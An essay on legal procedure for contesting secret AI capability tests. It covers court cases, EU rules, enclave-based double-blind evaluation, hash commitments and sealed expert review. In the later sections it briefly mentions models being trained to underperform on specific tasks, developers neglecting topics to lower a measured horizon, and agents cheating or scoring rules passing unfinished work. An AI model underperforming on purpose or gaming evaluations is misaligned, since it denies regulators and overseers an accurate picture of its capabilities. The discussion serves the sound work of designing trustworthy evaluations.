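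In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the U.S. Supreme Court stated a general rule that when government action seriously injures a person and depends on findings of fact, the government must show that person the evidence behind its case and give them a chance to disprove it. The rule is less decisive for the developer than it sounds, because the Court did not decide the case on constitutional grounds. It ruled for Greene because neither Congress nor the President had authorised the Defense Department to take away people's livelihoods without letting them confront the evidence. In *Cafeteria Workers v. McElroy* (1961), the Court described *Greene* in those narrower terms.

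If an agency kept the tasks from developers without express authority in the horizon statute, a developer could cite *Greene* to argue that Congress never approved such a procedure. If Congress expressly provided for secret tasks, the developer could no longer make that argument, and the courts would have to answer the constitutional question that *Greene* left open.

In *Willner*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution entitled a rejected bar applicant to notice of the grounds for his rejection and a hearing on them. Nathan Willner passed New York's bar examinations in 1936, but a committee of lawyers refused to certify his character. The committee had shown him a hostile letter from another lawyer and promised him a meeting with its writer, which never took place. He reapplied repeatedly over more than twenty years without learning why the committee had rejected him. The Court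 did not consider whether a candidate who fails the examination may inspect it, but later bar-examination cases address that question.

Justice Goldberg's concurrence in *Willner* helps identify which parts of a horizon measurement need the most scrutiny. He thought an applicant need not always be able to cross-examine witnesses. If the evidence is an undisputed document that the applicant has seen, a chance to explain it may be enough. But if the decision depends on a particular person's word, and the applicant questions that person's reliability, the applicant should be able to cross-examine that person. The pass-or-fail record of an automatically scored run is close to the undisputed document. An estimate of human time is closer to a witness statement, especially if the person who made it was paid more for a higher number, as the HCAST contributor reported in one case.

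The most recent of these disputes is also the closest to a secret test. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the Ralls Corporation, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four companies in March 2012. The companies planned to build wind farms in Oregon, near a naval installation. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of senior officials that reviews foreign purchases for security risks, restricted Ralls's access to the sites. The President then ordered Ralls to sell the companies.

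Ralls could submit evidence and talk to officials, but it did not know what it had to rebut. The court found this inadequate because Ralls "never had the opportunity to tailor its submission" to the government's concerns (Ropes & Gray, 2014). According to the National Law Review, the court required that an affected company at least learn of the official action, see the unclassified evidence behind it and have a chance to rebut that evidence. A developer could raise the same objection to a procedure that let it submit its own test results while the regulator disclosed only the number 10.

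The ruling has an exception for classified information, which due process does not require the government to disclose, according to an analysis on JD Supra. A regulator might therefore want to classify its task suite. It could have good grounds for classifying tasks about attacking computer networks, but hardly any for classifying a task about converting data between formats. For an ordinary task, it would have to argue by analogy that its interest in secrecy is as strong as the interest in protecting military information. The analogy is imperfect because a regulator can replace an exposed task at some cost, while disclosing a military secret may do permanent damage.

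The parties would also disagree about what counts as evidence. The regulator would say that the evidence is the model's performance and that the tasks are only the instrument, like a set of scales. A merchant accused of selling short weight needs to know the reading and have the scales checked, but does not need to own them. The developer would reply that a horizon has no meaning apart from the tasks, since a different suite can give the same model a very different result. Both have a point, because what counts as evidence depends on the challenge. The results are the evidence when the developer disputes the arithmetic, but the scoring rule is the evidence when the developer claims that it passes unfinished work. A court that followed *Ralls* would need a strong reason to let the regulator withhold that rule from everyone on the developer's side.

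### Why Congress exempted tests from formal hearings

The regulator's best legal authority is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general statute on how federal agencies make decisions. The Act requires a formal, trial-like hearing when another statute requires an agency to decide a case on the record. The U.S. Code's *Adjudications* lists six exceptions, including one for "proceedings in which decisions rest solely on inspections, tests, or elections". Early examples included pilots' certificates, the seaworthiness of ships, the inspection of locomotives and the grading of grain. The government read "solely" to include decisions that rest mainly on a test, even where another statute provides for a hearing.

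Congress made the exception because it thought that such methods of decision did not suit the hearing process. A government committee whose work preceded the Act had reasoned that these decisions depend on the judgment of the person who saw the ship or graded the grain. A lawyer could make that person testify, but the inspector's judgment would still settle the matter. This reasoning fits a horizon poorly, because a figure such as 10 hours comes from a series of recorded choices about tasks, human times, scoring and curves, and another analyst can examine each one. The closest equivalent to an inspector's judgment is a reviewer's decision that a particular run involved cheating, but someone else can still read the transcript.

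The committee also argued that the public cannot wait for a formal hearing when a ship or locomotive may be unsafe. Whether this applies to a horizon measurement depends on who can already use the model. If the developer has not released it, the regulator can keep it off the market while the parties argue, and most of the pressure for a quick decision comes from the developer. Waiting may be dangerous if customers already use the model or if the developer can run thousands of copies internally. At METR's pace, the measurement takes at least one to two weeks, so it is not the kind of on-the-spot decision the committee had in mind.

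Its remaining argument was that some facts are determined most accurately by inspection, as when a skilled inspector tests grain to grade it or a mechanic examines a ship's radio to see whether it works. The same is true of random error in a horizon measurement, where another test will usually settle more than a day of testimony. But repeating the measurement does not remove a systematic error. Before METR corrected its curve-fitting program in March 2026, running a model through it again would have produced the same bias, while an opposing statistician with the data and code could have found the mistake in a hearing.

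The wording of the Administrative Procedure Act's exemption for tests may well cover a horizon measurement, but the reasons behind the exemption apply only in part. A court would probably begin with the wording. If the regulator won there, it would avoid only the Act's formal hearing, which might not be required anyway if the horizon statute did not call for a decision on the record. Because the Act cannot override the Constitution, the developer could still demand notice, the regulator's reasons and a fair chance to answer them under the *Mathews* balancing test. Congress can also require a hearing on test results, as it has done for vehicle emissions.

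### The seat-belt test in United States v. Chrysler

The dispute between Chrysler and the government was about where to place a metal block in a seat belt test. A federal standard required the anchorages that hold seat belts to a car to withstand a force that rises to 3,000 pounds over 30 seconds and then stays there for another 10. The tester applies the force with a pelvic body block, an L-shaped piece of metal that stands in for a person's hips. The standard did not specify where to place the block.

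When Chrysler tested its 1995 Cirrus and Stratus designs in November 1993, it put the block against the seat back, and the anchorages passed. In July 1995 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which enforces the standard, hired a laboratory to test a Cirrus. The laboratory put the block further forward to keep the buckles and webbing from breaking. It could instead have replaced the webbing with wire rope, which the standard allowed. With the block forward, one rear anchorage failed after about 24 seconds at 2,829 pounds, less than 6% short of the required force.

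Chrysler argued that it had used a permitted procedure and passed. It did not claim that the laboratory had made a measurement error, because it had repeated the test with the block forward and got a similar result. NHTSA admitted in December 1995 that its rules did not specify a position for the block, but it relied on a 1991 notice under which anchorages must pass with the belt and other vehicle features "at any adjustment". In June 1996 it ordered Chrysler to recall about 91,000 cars, and sued when the company refused.

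The trial judge found that a reasonable manufacturer could not have known which position NHTSA expected, but ordered the recall anyway. The D.C. Circuit reversed that order in October 1998, holding that an agency must give fair notice of a requirement before it deprives a company of property for breaking it. The court asked whether a company acting in good faith could have identified the agency's standard with "ascertainable certainty".

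Chrysler could not have done so. The 1991 notice did not mention the block. NHTSA's diagram of a typical test showed it against the seat back, and the agency had run tests that way. The rule allowing wire rope also suggested this position, since the buckles could break when the block was against the seat. By the time of the lawsuit, NHTSA was arguing that the block should be 2 to 6.5 inches from the seat back, a range it had taken from a different safety standard. Its laboratory had not fully complied either, because the height and angle of the block were wrong. The judges wrote that Chrysler might have satisfied NHTSA with "extraordinary intuition or with the aid of a psychic", but that the law did not demand this.

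The court confined its decision to the failure to meet a standard. NHTSA never claimed that the cars were unsafe, and it could have ordered a recall for a safety defect under a separate provision. A regulator with independent evidence that an AI model was dangerous might likewise act under another power, even if its horizon measurement was flawed.

### What the regulator has to publish

Like Chrysler's metal block, the harness in a horizon measurement is part of the testing equipment and can change the result while the product stays the same. If a statute applied a duty to models with "a horizon of 8 hours" without specifying how to measure it, a developer could argue that it had no way of knowing which harness, success rate, curve or source of human times the regulator would use, or how the regulator would treat cheating.

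To give fair notice, the regulator would have to publish all of these choices before the test, along with the rule for deciding whether a result exceeds the threshold. It might not have to publish the tasks. Someone taking a driving test knows the rules of the road and what counts as a failure, but not which streets the examiner will choose. The court in *Chrysler* required that a company be able to identify the standard, but did not promise that the company could predict its result.

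The comparison is imperfect because Chrysler could repeat the whole test in its own laboratory. Publishing that test did little harm, since making an anchorage pass generally means making it stronger. Training a model on known tasks, however, can raise its score without making it much better at other work. The regulator therefore has a reason to keep the tasks secret that NHTSA did not have, but secrecy makes it harder for the developer to check before release whether its model exceeds the threshold.

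Nguyen and Fithian define a horizon relative to a distribution of tasks, D, which suggests what a regulator must disclose and what it can keep secret. Without D, "a horizon of 8 hours" is not a definite standard, so fair notice would require the regulator to describe the kinds of work in D, the range of task lengths, the weight of each kind of work and the method of choosing tasks. The regulator can keep the particular tasks it draws from D secret. It should also publish practice tasks from the same distribution so that developers can estimate their results in advance.

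The drawback of this boundary is that a developer that knows the kinds of work in D can train for them. A regulator would therefore like to keep the description vague, while a developer's lawyers would want it precise. A vague description also makes it easier for the regulator to change the suite without announcing a new standard. If a regulator changed its suite as much as METR did in January 2026, after a developer had planned its release around the old one, the developer could argue that the standard had changed.

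Fair notice would be less of an obstacle if the statute imposed duties only after the measurement. The recall in *Chrysler* concerned cars that the company had already built and sold, believing they complied. A developer that learns its result before release, and must take precautions only from then on, has not unknowingly broken a rule. It could still complain about wasted investment, but that complaint is weaker than Chrysler's.

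### Obeying the result while contesting it

Winning its appeal spared Chrysler the remaining repairs and reports but did not undo everything that had already happened. The appeals court had refused to suspend the recall order during the appeal, so the company had already notified owners and offered repairs. In August 1998, eleven weeks before the reversal, the trial judge had also fined it $800,000, the maximum for a related series of violations. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained in *United States v. Chrysler Corp* (1998) that the company had neither obeyed NHTSA's 1996 order nor asked a court to suspend it, although it knew by then how the agency interpreted the standard.

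Under the recall statute, a manufacturer can avoid the penalty for failing to notify owners if it wins its case or persuades a judge to suspend enforcement. To get a suspension, it must show that its refusal is reasonable and that it is likely to win. The trial judge, quoting an earlier case, wrote that the policy is to discourage disobedience except by a manufacturer certain enough of its position to risk a penalty. Chrysler could judge its chances because it had the standard, the laboratory's result and a car to test. A developer that suspects the scoring rule is faulty but cannot read the rule would struggle to show that it is likely to win, so it would usually have to obey before its challenge was decided.

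A horizon statute could copy the more regular procedure in the Clean Air Act. A manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a new vehicle, and the EPA may test vehicles from the production line to see whether they conform to the certificate. If they fail, the EPA may suspend or revoke it. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, the manufacturer can then demand a hearing on whether the tests "have been properly conducted" and whether the EPA applied any sampling methods properly. The EPA must decide on the record of that hearing, and the certificate stays suspended in the meantime.

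A manufacturer that loses has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the decision. The court may send the case back for new evidence if the evidence is material and the manufacturer had good reason not to present it earlier. This could matter to a developer that discovers a defect in a task only after the regulator has retired and published it. The Act also requires the EPA to set its test methods by regulation, which provides the kind of notice that Chrysler lacked.

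The EPA's regulations on engines and equipment limit a hearing about test results to four issues (*Subpart G—Hearings*, eCFR, 2016). Each has a rough counterpart in a horizon measurement.

| Issue at an emissions hearing | Counterpart in a horizon measurement |
|---|---|
| Did the testers follow the regulations? | Did the regulator use the prescribed harness, budget, number of runs and curve? |
| Was the equipment calibrated and working? | Do the scoring rules work, and are the human times right? |
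| Did the agency follow its sampling procedure? | Did the regulator choose the tasks by its published rule? |
| Does the problem affect products from other plants? | Does the result apply to other variants of the model? |

A manufacturer cannot use any of these issues to argue that the prescribed test is a bad one. A horizon hearing on the same pattern would let the developer prove that the regulator had miscalculated the curve, but not that another curve predicts better. The developer would have to make that second argument when the regulator first proposed the rule. The EPA also grants a hearing only if the request raises a substantial factual issue that could change the outcome. In the invented case, that would mean one or more errors that together reduce the horizon by more than 20%. A developer without access to the tasks might struggle to show this, because it has to summarise its evidence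 in the request within 30 days.

The EPA's hearings are informal, but the parties can cross-examine witnesses, and the presiding officer must give written reasons. Anyone can buy the transcript, so a dispute about secret tasks would need a closed hearing.

Making a result bind immediately is easier to defend when the restriction is narrow. Under rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), a certificate lapsed at once for a particular vehicle that failed, but the EPA had to wait at least ten days after a failed audit before suspending it for the whole configuration. Suspending a certificate stops the manufacturer from selling vehicles it makes later or still has in its possession. A horizon statute could similarly require the developer to notify the authority and strengthen its security immediately, but allow some days for an objection before forbidding the release of the whole model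 family.

### The right to be heard in the European Union

Under European law, the right to be heard does not depend on a balancing test like the one in *Mathews*. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles a person to be heard before an EU institution takes an individual measure against them. It also entitles them to see their file, subject to legitimate confidentiality, and to receive reasons for the decision. The EU's AI Act applies the right to be heard through more specific rules.

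Article 92 of the Act empowers the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose AI model, either itself or through independent experts. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, Article 93 allows the Commission to ask the provider to reduce that risk. The Commission can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 94 gives providers the same procedural rights that Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, on product surveillance, gives manufacturers and sellers. The authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally allow the company at least 10 working days to respond before it acts. If the matter is too urgent to wait, the authority must hear the company as soon as possible after acting and promptly review the measure.

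Under these rules, a horizon of 10 hours would be evidence of risk but would not automatically trigger a duty. A provider could therefore argue that the measurement was wrong, or that even a correct measurement of 10 hours did not show a serious risk. The second argument would be irrelevant under the invented statute, which has a fixed line at 8 hours. The European hearing is therefore broader, but the Commission also has more room to rely on other evidence if the measurement turns out to be weak.

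*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, in force since August 2026, adds details about evaluations and fines. It lets the European Commission require a provider to switch off logging that could record what the evaluators do with the model. This would help keep tasks secret when a closed model runs on its developer's own servers. When choosing outside experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they had with the provider or its competitors in at least the previous 12 months. The provider may object that an expert is not independent, which gives it some influence over who conducts the test, even if it cannot see the tasks.

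Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for written observations. These can run to 50 pages, with evidence in annexes that do not count towards the limit. The provider can also ask for access to the Commission's file. For a dispute about a curve or a set of human times, 50 pages plus annexes should be enough. If the provider wants people to attempt the disputed tasks again, 21 days may be too short, in which case it would have to ask for an extension.

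The Commission can also act before any of this begins. Article 5(3) of the regulation allows it to order interim measures, which can keep a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the AI Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to an infringement of the Act. A high horizon alone would not meet that test, because the Act does not prohibit long horizons. It could, however, support a finding that a provider had failed to assess or reduce a systemic risk. Article 5(3) does not itself provide for a hearing beforehand, although the Charter and the rule for urgent cases in Article 18 presumably still apply.

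A provider that sues the Commission in the EU courts must normally comply with the contested measure while the case continues. The judges can suspend the measure, but they require proof of serious and irreparable harm, and financial loss rarely qualifies. The provider would have to show that waiting for the judgment would threaten its survival or permanently change its market position.

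## Checks a developer can make while the tasks stay hidden

When a regulator tests a model through its developer's own servers, the developer can read and copy the tasks. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing ways of testing proprietary models protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly. The regulator can order the developer not to record the test, or it can run the test in a sealed part of a computer that the developer cannot read. Either measure leaves the developer without its own record, so it needs another way to check that the regulator did what it claims.

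### Testing without the developer's records

Article 2(3) of the European Commission's 2026 regulation allows an order to disable logging only to the extent necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider could therefore ask to log each request's arrival time and length, but not its text.

Even under an order to stop logging, the servers still handle the tasks in readable form, so the Commission has to trust the provider or inspect its systems. Article 2(2) allows inspection, since the Commission may request access to the hosting infrastructure. It may also request access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which would let it run the test on its own machines. Developers guard their weights closely, and Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no outside evaluator that has received a readable copy of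 a frontier model's weights in order to protect a benchmark.

A secure enclave avoids this choice. It is a part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts, so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The developer loads its weights, the regulator loads its tasks, and neither can see what the other loaded.

If the logs are off or the test runs in an enclave, the developer cannot tell from its own files whether its model crashed halfway through a task, ran out of budget or cheated, because only the regulator has the transcripts. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a partial remedy for a similar problem, in which a public agency scores grant applications with an AI model and a secret rubric. The enclave would issue a signed, timestamped record linking the application, the rubric and the score, which an appeal board could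 check. In a horizon test, the enclave could sign the transcript of every run in the same way. The developer still could not read the transcripts, but a judge who opened one later would know that nobody had altered it.

### The double-blind pilot

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a test of the enclave approach in August 2026. Google DeepMind supplied the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The secret prompts came from MLCommons, a consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran the MLCommons test, and the Singapore institute ran its own, on harmful content in Singapore's context. OpenMined, another non-profit, supplied the PySyft software.

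The MLCommons prompts came from the reserve set of its AILuminate safety benchmark. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered hazards such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and self-harm.

Trask and colleagues describe the procedure in detail:

1. One party rents a machine with an enclave and starts it. This gives that party no special power except to switch the machine off.
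2. The enclave produces an attestation, which is a signed statement of what software it is running. The processor computes a short fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads, and signs the fingerprints with a key derived from a secret that the manufacturer burned into the chip. Each party checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the software it expects. It also sends a random number that the attestation must include, so that nobody can reuse an old one.
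3. Each party uploads its files in encrypted form. The developer sends the weights and the code that runs them, and the evaluator sends the prompts and the evaluation code. The parties can exchange dummy versions beforehand to make sure that their code fits together.
4. Each party reviews the other's code, and the enclave runs it only after both approve. A party can black out trade secrets, but the blacked-out parts may use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
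5. The enclave runs the test and releases the output to whichever party the two have chosen. It then shuts down, which destroys the key to its memory.

In the general design, only aggregate results leave the enclave. In the AVERI test, however, AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the model's answers. Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. A regulator would want the same arrangement for a horizon test, because its reviewers need the transcripts to detect cheating.

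Trask and colleagues report no scores, so their paper shows that the procedure ran but not how well Gemini did. They also did not measure the overhead, and took their figure of less than 5% extra computing from a 2023 blog post by NVIDIA, which makes the chips. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of running a small Llama model in an enclave without a graphics chip. Processing 100,000 tokens (small pieces of text) cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics chip. They expected an enclave with a suitable graphics chip to cost about five times as much as normal processing, far more than NVIDIA's figure would suggest. A regulator would have to measure the overhead on its own tasks, since a slow enclave could make an agent exceed a time limit.

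The enclave's protection also depends on the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer not colluding. In the pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation, so Google helped to certify that it could not see the prompts. Some of the code that runs Gemini was proprietary, and the engineers thought replacing it would take too much work. AVERI could not inspect all of this code or confine it to the agreed list of functions, but accepted the arrangement. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its fingerprint, because each build requires private signing keys.

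A regulator could reduce its dependence on Google by renting the enclave from another cloud company, but it would still need a version of the model's code it could inspect. According to Trask and colleagues, legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing.

An enclave can also run approved software with unapproved settings. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), a security firm's account of auditing an enclave system at Meta, advises developers never to trust data that the attestation does not cover. In a horizon test, that data could include the agent's budget. Someone able to load the budget after the attestation could halve it without changing any fingerprint.

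The pilot still improves on its forerunner. In 2024, OpenMined, the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic tried the method on GPT-2, a public model from 2019, with five rows of a public dataset. In 2026, Google DeepMind, MLCommons and the Singapore institute all entrusted real secrets to the method. But the pilot's model ran on a single graphics chip and only answered prompts. An agent that works for ten hours also needs a computer to work on, which would have to be inside the enclave too, and the largest models need many chips. Trask and colleagues leave enclaves of that size to future work.

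### Committing to the tasks in advance

An attestation shows which software ran, but a developer may also suspect that the regulator changed a task or a human time after seeing the result. A hash commitment guards against this. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody has a practical way to find two different files with the same one. A regulator can therefore publish a file's hash and later prove that the file has not changed.

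Suppose the regulator's file for one task gives a human time of 6 hours. Before the test, the regulator adds a long random number to the file and publishes the file's hash. The model passes the task, and an official who wants a higher horizon changes the 6 to a 10. When the developer contests the result, a judge asks for the file and computes its hash. The hash doesn't match the published one, so the judge knows somebody altered the file.

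The random number keeps the contents secret. Without it, a developer that had guessed the rest of the file could try 5 hours, 6 hours and so on in the file, computing the hash each time until one matched. *Verifiable Exponential Mechanism for Median Estimation* (2025) calls a commitment "binding" if its maker cannot change the contents afterwards, and "hiding" if it reveals nothing about them.

The regulator can prove that a disputed task belonged to the suite while keeping the other tasks secret. *Reliable and Private Utility Signaling for Data Markets* (2025) describes a standard method, the Merkle tree, in which a computer hashes every item separately and then combines the hashes in pairs until only one remains. The regulator publishes that last hash. In a dispute over one task from a suite of 228, it would show the judge that task and at most eight other hashes.

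If the commitment covers the tasks, scoring rules, human times, harness and analysis code, the regulator cannot swap a task, drop one that the model failed or adjust the curve after it knows the result. It could still commit to several suites and later present the one it prefers, so the statute should allow only one registered commitment per test. Bicakci recommends that an independent body keep the official list of approved hashes, because an agency that keeps its own list has a conflict of interest.

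To prove that the regulator used the committed tasks, the commitment must be part of the attestation. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the enclave publishes a signed entry in a public log that links the hashes of the model, the test code and the dataset to the result. The developer also cannot submit a weak variant and release a stronger one under the same name, because the released model would have a different hash. If the regulator accepts only logged tests, the log would also show how many variants the developer had submitted.

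### What the regulator can hand over

The enclave in Schnabl and colleagues' design outputs a single aggregate result. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) likewise proposes AI chips that would reveal only the final result to either party, partly so that developers cannot train their models to underperform on specific tasks. A developer that wants to contest a horizon needs more than an overall score, because the fitted curve has two unknowns, the horizon and the steepness, and one score cannot determine both. To estimate horizons from overall benchmark scores, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had to assume that the steepness equalled the average on METR's own tasks.

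Without showing any hidden task, a regulator could give the developer:

- the program that calculates the horizon;
- the result of every run, with code numbers in place of the names of tasks and families;
- the human time of each task, with the number of successful and failed attempts behind it or a note that it is an estimate;
- the harness, with its time limit, budget and number of runs;
- sample tasks that the regulator wrote and selected in the same way as the hidden ones.

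METR already publishes much of this for both its old and new suites, as its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) notes. Harness settings are also easy to disclose. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* names the harness used for most models, notes that METR modified it slightly for two of them, and reports about eight runs per task.

The number of human attempts matters because a single time per task does not show how uncertain that time is. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an online post by an outsider, refits METR's model using METR's public data. Commenters on the post considered modelling the spread of human times, but concluded that one figure per task provides too little information. A statistician who works with METR welcomed the post and had built a similar model. A regulator could also benefit from such outside checks.

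### Refitting the curve in the invented case

Suppose the regulator in the invented case measured its 10-hour horizon on 50 tasks, ten at each of five lengths, and the agent attempted every task six times. The developer receives the rows and groups them by task length.

| Human time on the regulator's list | Runs passed, out of 60 | Source of the human time | Time after the developer's correction |
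|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 hours | 48 | Timed attempts | 2.5 hours |
| 5 hours | 40 | Timed attempts | 5 hours |
| 10 hours | 30 | Estimates | 6 hours |
| 20 hours | 20 | Estimates | 12 hours |
| 40 hours | 12 | Estimates | 24 hours |

The developer first runs the regulator's program on these rows and gets 10 hours, so the arithmetic is right. It notices that the regulator estimated the times of the longer tasks instead of measuring them. The sample tasks include some long ones whose times were estimated in the same way. The developer pays professionals to attempt these long sample tasks, and the professionals take 40% less time on average than the regulator estimated. It cuts the three longest times in the rows by 40%, leaves the other two alone and refits the curve. The horizon falls to 7.3 hours, below the 8-hour line.

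The correction lowers the horizon by only 27% because the times for the shorter tasks do not change. If it had applied to every task, the horizon would have fallen by 40%, to 6 hours. The developer therefore needs a large error in the estimates to escape the duty this way. If the professionals had been only 30% faster than the estimates, the horizon would have been 8.0 hours, at the threshold.

The regulator could object that the developer picked unusually quick professionals, or people who already knew that type of work. To answer this, the developer would have to follow the regulator's rules for recruiting and paying testers and report every attempt, including failures. The results would still not prove that any particular hidden task has the wrong time, but they should be enough to get a hearing under a rule like the EPA's.

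The argument also depends on the samples resembling the hidden tasks, but a regulator could release only its best-documented ones. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) presents software that would prevent this. The regulator would first commit to its whole pool of tasks, and a public source of random numbers would then determine which ones to reveal. The software is fast enough, committing to 100,000 items in a fifth of a second, but its use in a real benchmark is still being planned.

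Finding enough tasks to reveal is harder. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 public practice prompts per language alongside 12,000 private ones. Short prompts are easy to write in such numbers, but METR's suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more in January 2026. Revealing ten of those would use up almost a third of the tasks that matter most for a strong model.

### Why a verified test can still be wrong

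Attestations and commitments can prove that the regulator ran the stated test on the stated model, but not that the tasks were sound. Suppose a scoring rule passes unfinished work. Its hash is the same before and after the test, the enclave applies it as written to all six runs, and the log records six successes that the model did not earn. Bicakci makes the same point about grants, where attestation of a flawed rubric proves only that the agency applied it consistently.

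Sample tasks chosen at random from the pool give some indirect evidence about the hidden ones. If 10% of the pool were faulty, ten random tasks would include at least one faulty task about 65% of the time. A developer that found one could argue that the hidden tasks probably contain similar faults. It could not say which hidden tasks were faulty, or whether the faults raised or lowered its own result, unless someone read those tasks.

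### Whether the results help a developer train for the next test

A regulator can release results for individual tasks without revealing what the tasks involve. It may hesitate because a developer could use the results to prepare its next model, but a row might show only that the model failed task 114, a 12-hour task, on all six runs. The developer would then know how long the task is but have nothing specific to practise on.

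The rows become more useful if the developer also knows the topics. *How to game the METR plot*, an online critique, points out that METR's data for 2025 had only 14 tasks in the range of one to four hours, where the best models' horizons then fell. It argues that because the topics were public, a developer could easily train for these tasks, sometimes without meaning to. A developer with both topics and results would also know which topics to work on, or which to neglect if it wanted a low horizon.

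Removing the names may not be enough to hide the topics. If a published description mentions a data-conversion task that takes 56 minutes, a row with a time of exactly 56 minutes reveals that task's topic. The regulator could round human times to the nearest 10%, which would hardly affect a refit because individual attempts at the same task vary by far more than 10%.

Repeated tests are a greater risk. A developer that submitted five variants and received results under the same code numbers could see which changes in training affected which tasks, even without knowing the tasks' topics. Assigning new code numbers for every test might not prevent this, because the developer might still match the rows by their human times. Limiting the number of official tests would be more effective. The regulator could also give the rows only to a developer that formally contests a result.

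With these limits, the rows are worth releasing because they let the developer check the arithmetic, the curve and the effect of any correction to the human times, while revealing little about how to pass the tasks. Detailed topic labels are riskier, so a regulator could start with broad categories such as "data processing" or "machine learning" and provide finer labels only if the developer shows why its challenge depends on them.

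## Sealed review by the developer's outside experts

A developer that suspects that a scoring rule passes unfinished work needs someone on its side to read the rule. In a sealed review, the developer picks outside experts, who inspect the secret tasks but may not tell it what the tasks contain. An American power company offered a union this kind of review in the 1970s, and their dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court.

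### The aptitude tests at Detroit Edison

In 1971 the Detroit Edison Company invited workers at its power plant in Monroe, Michigan, to apply for six jobs maintaining and calibrating the plant's instruments. Ten workers from the union's bargaining unit applied, and all ten failed the company's aptitude tests. The company gave the jobs to people from outside the unit. According to FindLaw's copy of the judgment, the union's contract required promotion by seniority unless the candidates' abilities were significantly different. The union filed a grievance, claiming that the tests were unfair and that the company had wrongly passed over senior workers.

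Detroit Edison gave the union its studies of how well the tests predicted performance, an outside consultant's report, its scoring procedures and the applicants' scores with names removed. It also supplied 146 sample questions, according to the transcript of the oral argument in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Detroit Edison Company v. National Labor Relations Board* (1978). But it refused to release the actual questions and answer sheets, because the tests worked only if applicants had not prepared for them.

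The union accepted that the tests predicted performance well on the whole. The pass mark was 10.3, and the company's lawyer said about 80% of people who scored above it would do the job well, while about 80% of those who scored below it would not. The union was concerned about the other 20% of low scorers, who would do the job well despite failing the test. The sample questions asked about words such as "homage" and "droll". With the answer sheets, the union might have shown that an experienced worker had failed on questions like these rather than on the science questions.

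An arbitrator decided the grievance without seeing the tests. He found them reliable but thought the pass mark was too high. He told the company to reconsider three applicants who had scored between 9.3 and 10.3, and one of them got a job. He also thought the union's lack of access to the tests had not hurt its case.

Meanwhile, the union had complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labour law. At the start of the hearing, the company offered to give the tests and answer sheets to an industrial psychologist chosen by the union. The union refused, arguing that it should not have to employ an outsider for ordinary grievance work. The administrative judge adopted the company's proposal, but the Board overruled him and ordered the company to give everything directly to the union. The union could use the tests for the grievance, but it had to return them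 afterwards and could not copy them or show them to past or future applicants.

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the Board's order in March 1979 by five votes to four. According to the syllabus of *Detroit Edison Co. v. NLRB* (1979), the majority found that the order did not protect the tests well enough. The union had not been a party when the appeals court enforced the order, so a judge might have had no power to punish it for breaking the restrictions. Punishment also would not address the most realistic danger, an accidental leak, which the company's lawyer had described as papers left on somebody's desk or in a drawer without proper safeguards.

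Justice White, writing for the dissenters, thought the majority exaggerated the danger of a leak. He reasoned that the union had dealt with the company since about 1943 and would not want to damage that relationship. A leak would also harm any union members who could pass the test fairly. He objected that the company's plan would give a psychologist a central role in work that Congress had given to the union, and that the cost might discourage the union from asking for the tests. The Board's lawyer had argued that an engineer who knew power plants might help the union more than a psychologist.

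The majority did not decide whether the company had to show the tests to anyone, because the company had not disputed that duty before the Board. The Court considered only how the company should disclose them. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit then refused to enforce direct delivery to the union in *National Labor Relations Board v. The Detroit Edison Company* (1979), but it did not order delivery to a psychologist. The case therefore supports sealed review as a reasonable compromise but does not establish a right to it.

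### What applies to a regulator's own test

A developer's engineers, like the union's members, would benefit from knowing the questions, and even an honest engineer who has read a task might later build a training exercise that resembles it. The Court's doubts about the union's promise therefore also apply to a developer's promise to keep the tasks away from its training staff. Outside experts who sign an agreement with the regulator are easier to hold responsible, as long as the law sets a penalty for breaking it.

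The rest of the comparison is weaker. In Detroit Edison, an employer held the secret and owed the union information under a labour statute, so the Court did not consider any constitutional right. A regulator that both writes the test and restricts the product must satisfy due process, but the case does not establish that sealed review is enough to do so, or that due process requires it. The union, unlike a developer that disputes the scoring rules, had also accepted that the tests were valid on the whole, which helps explain why the arbitrator could decide without them.

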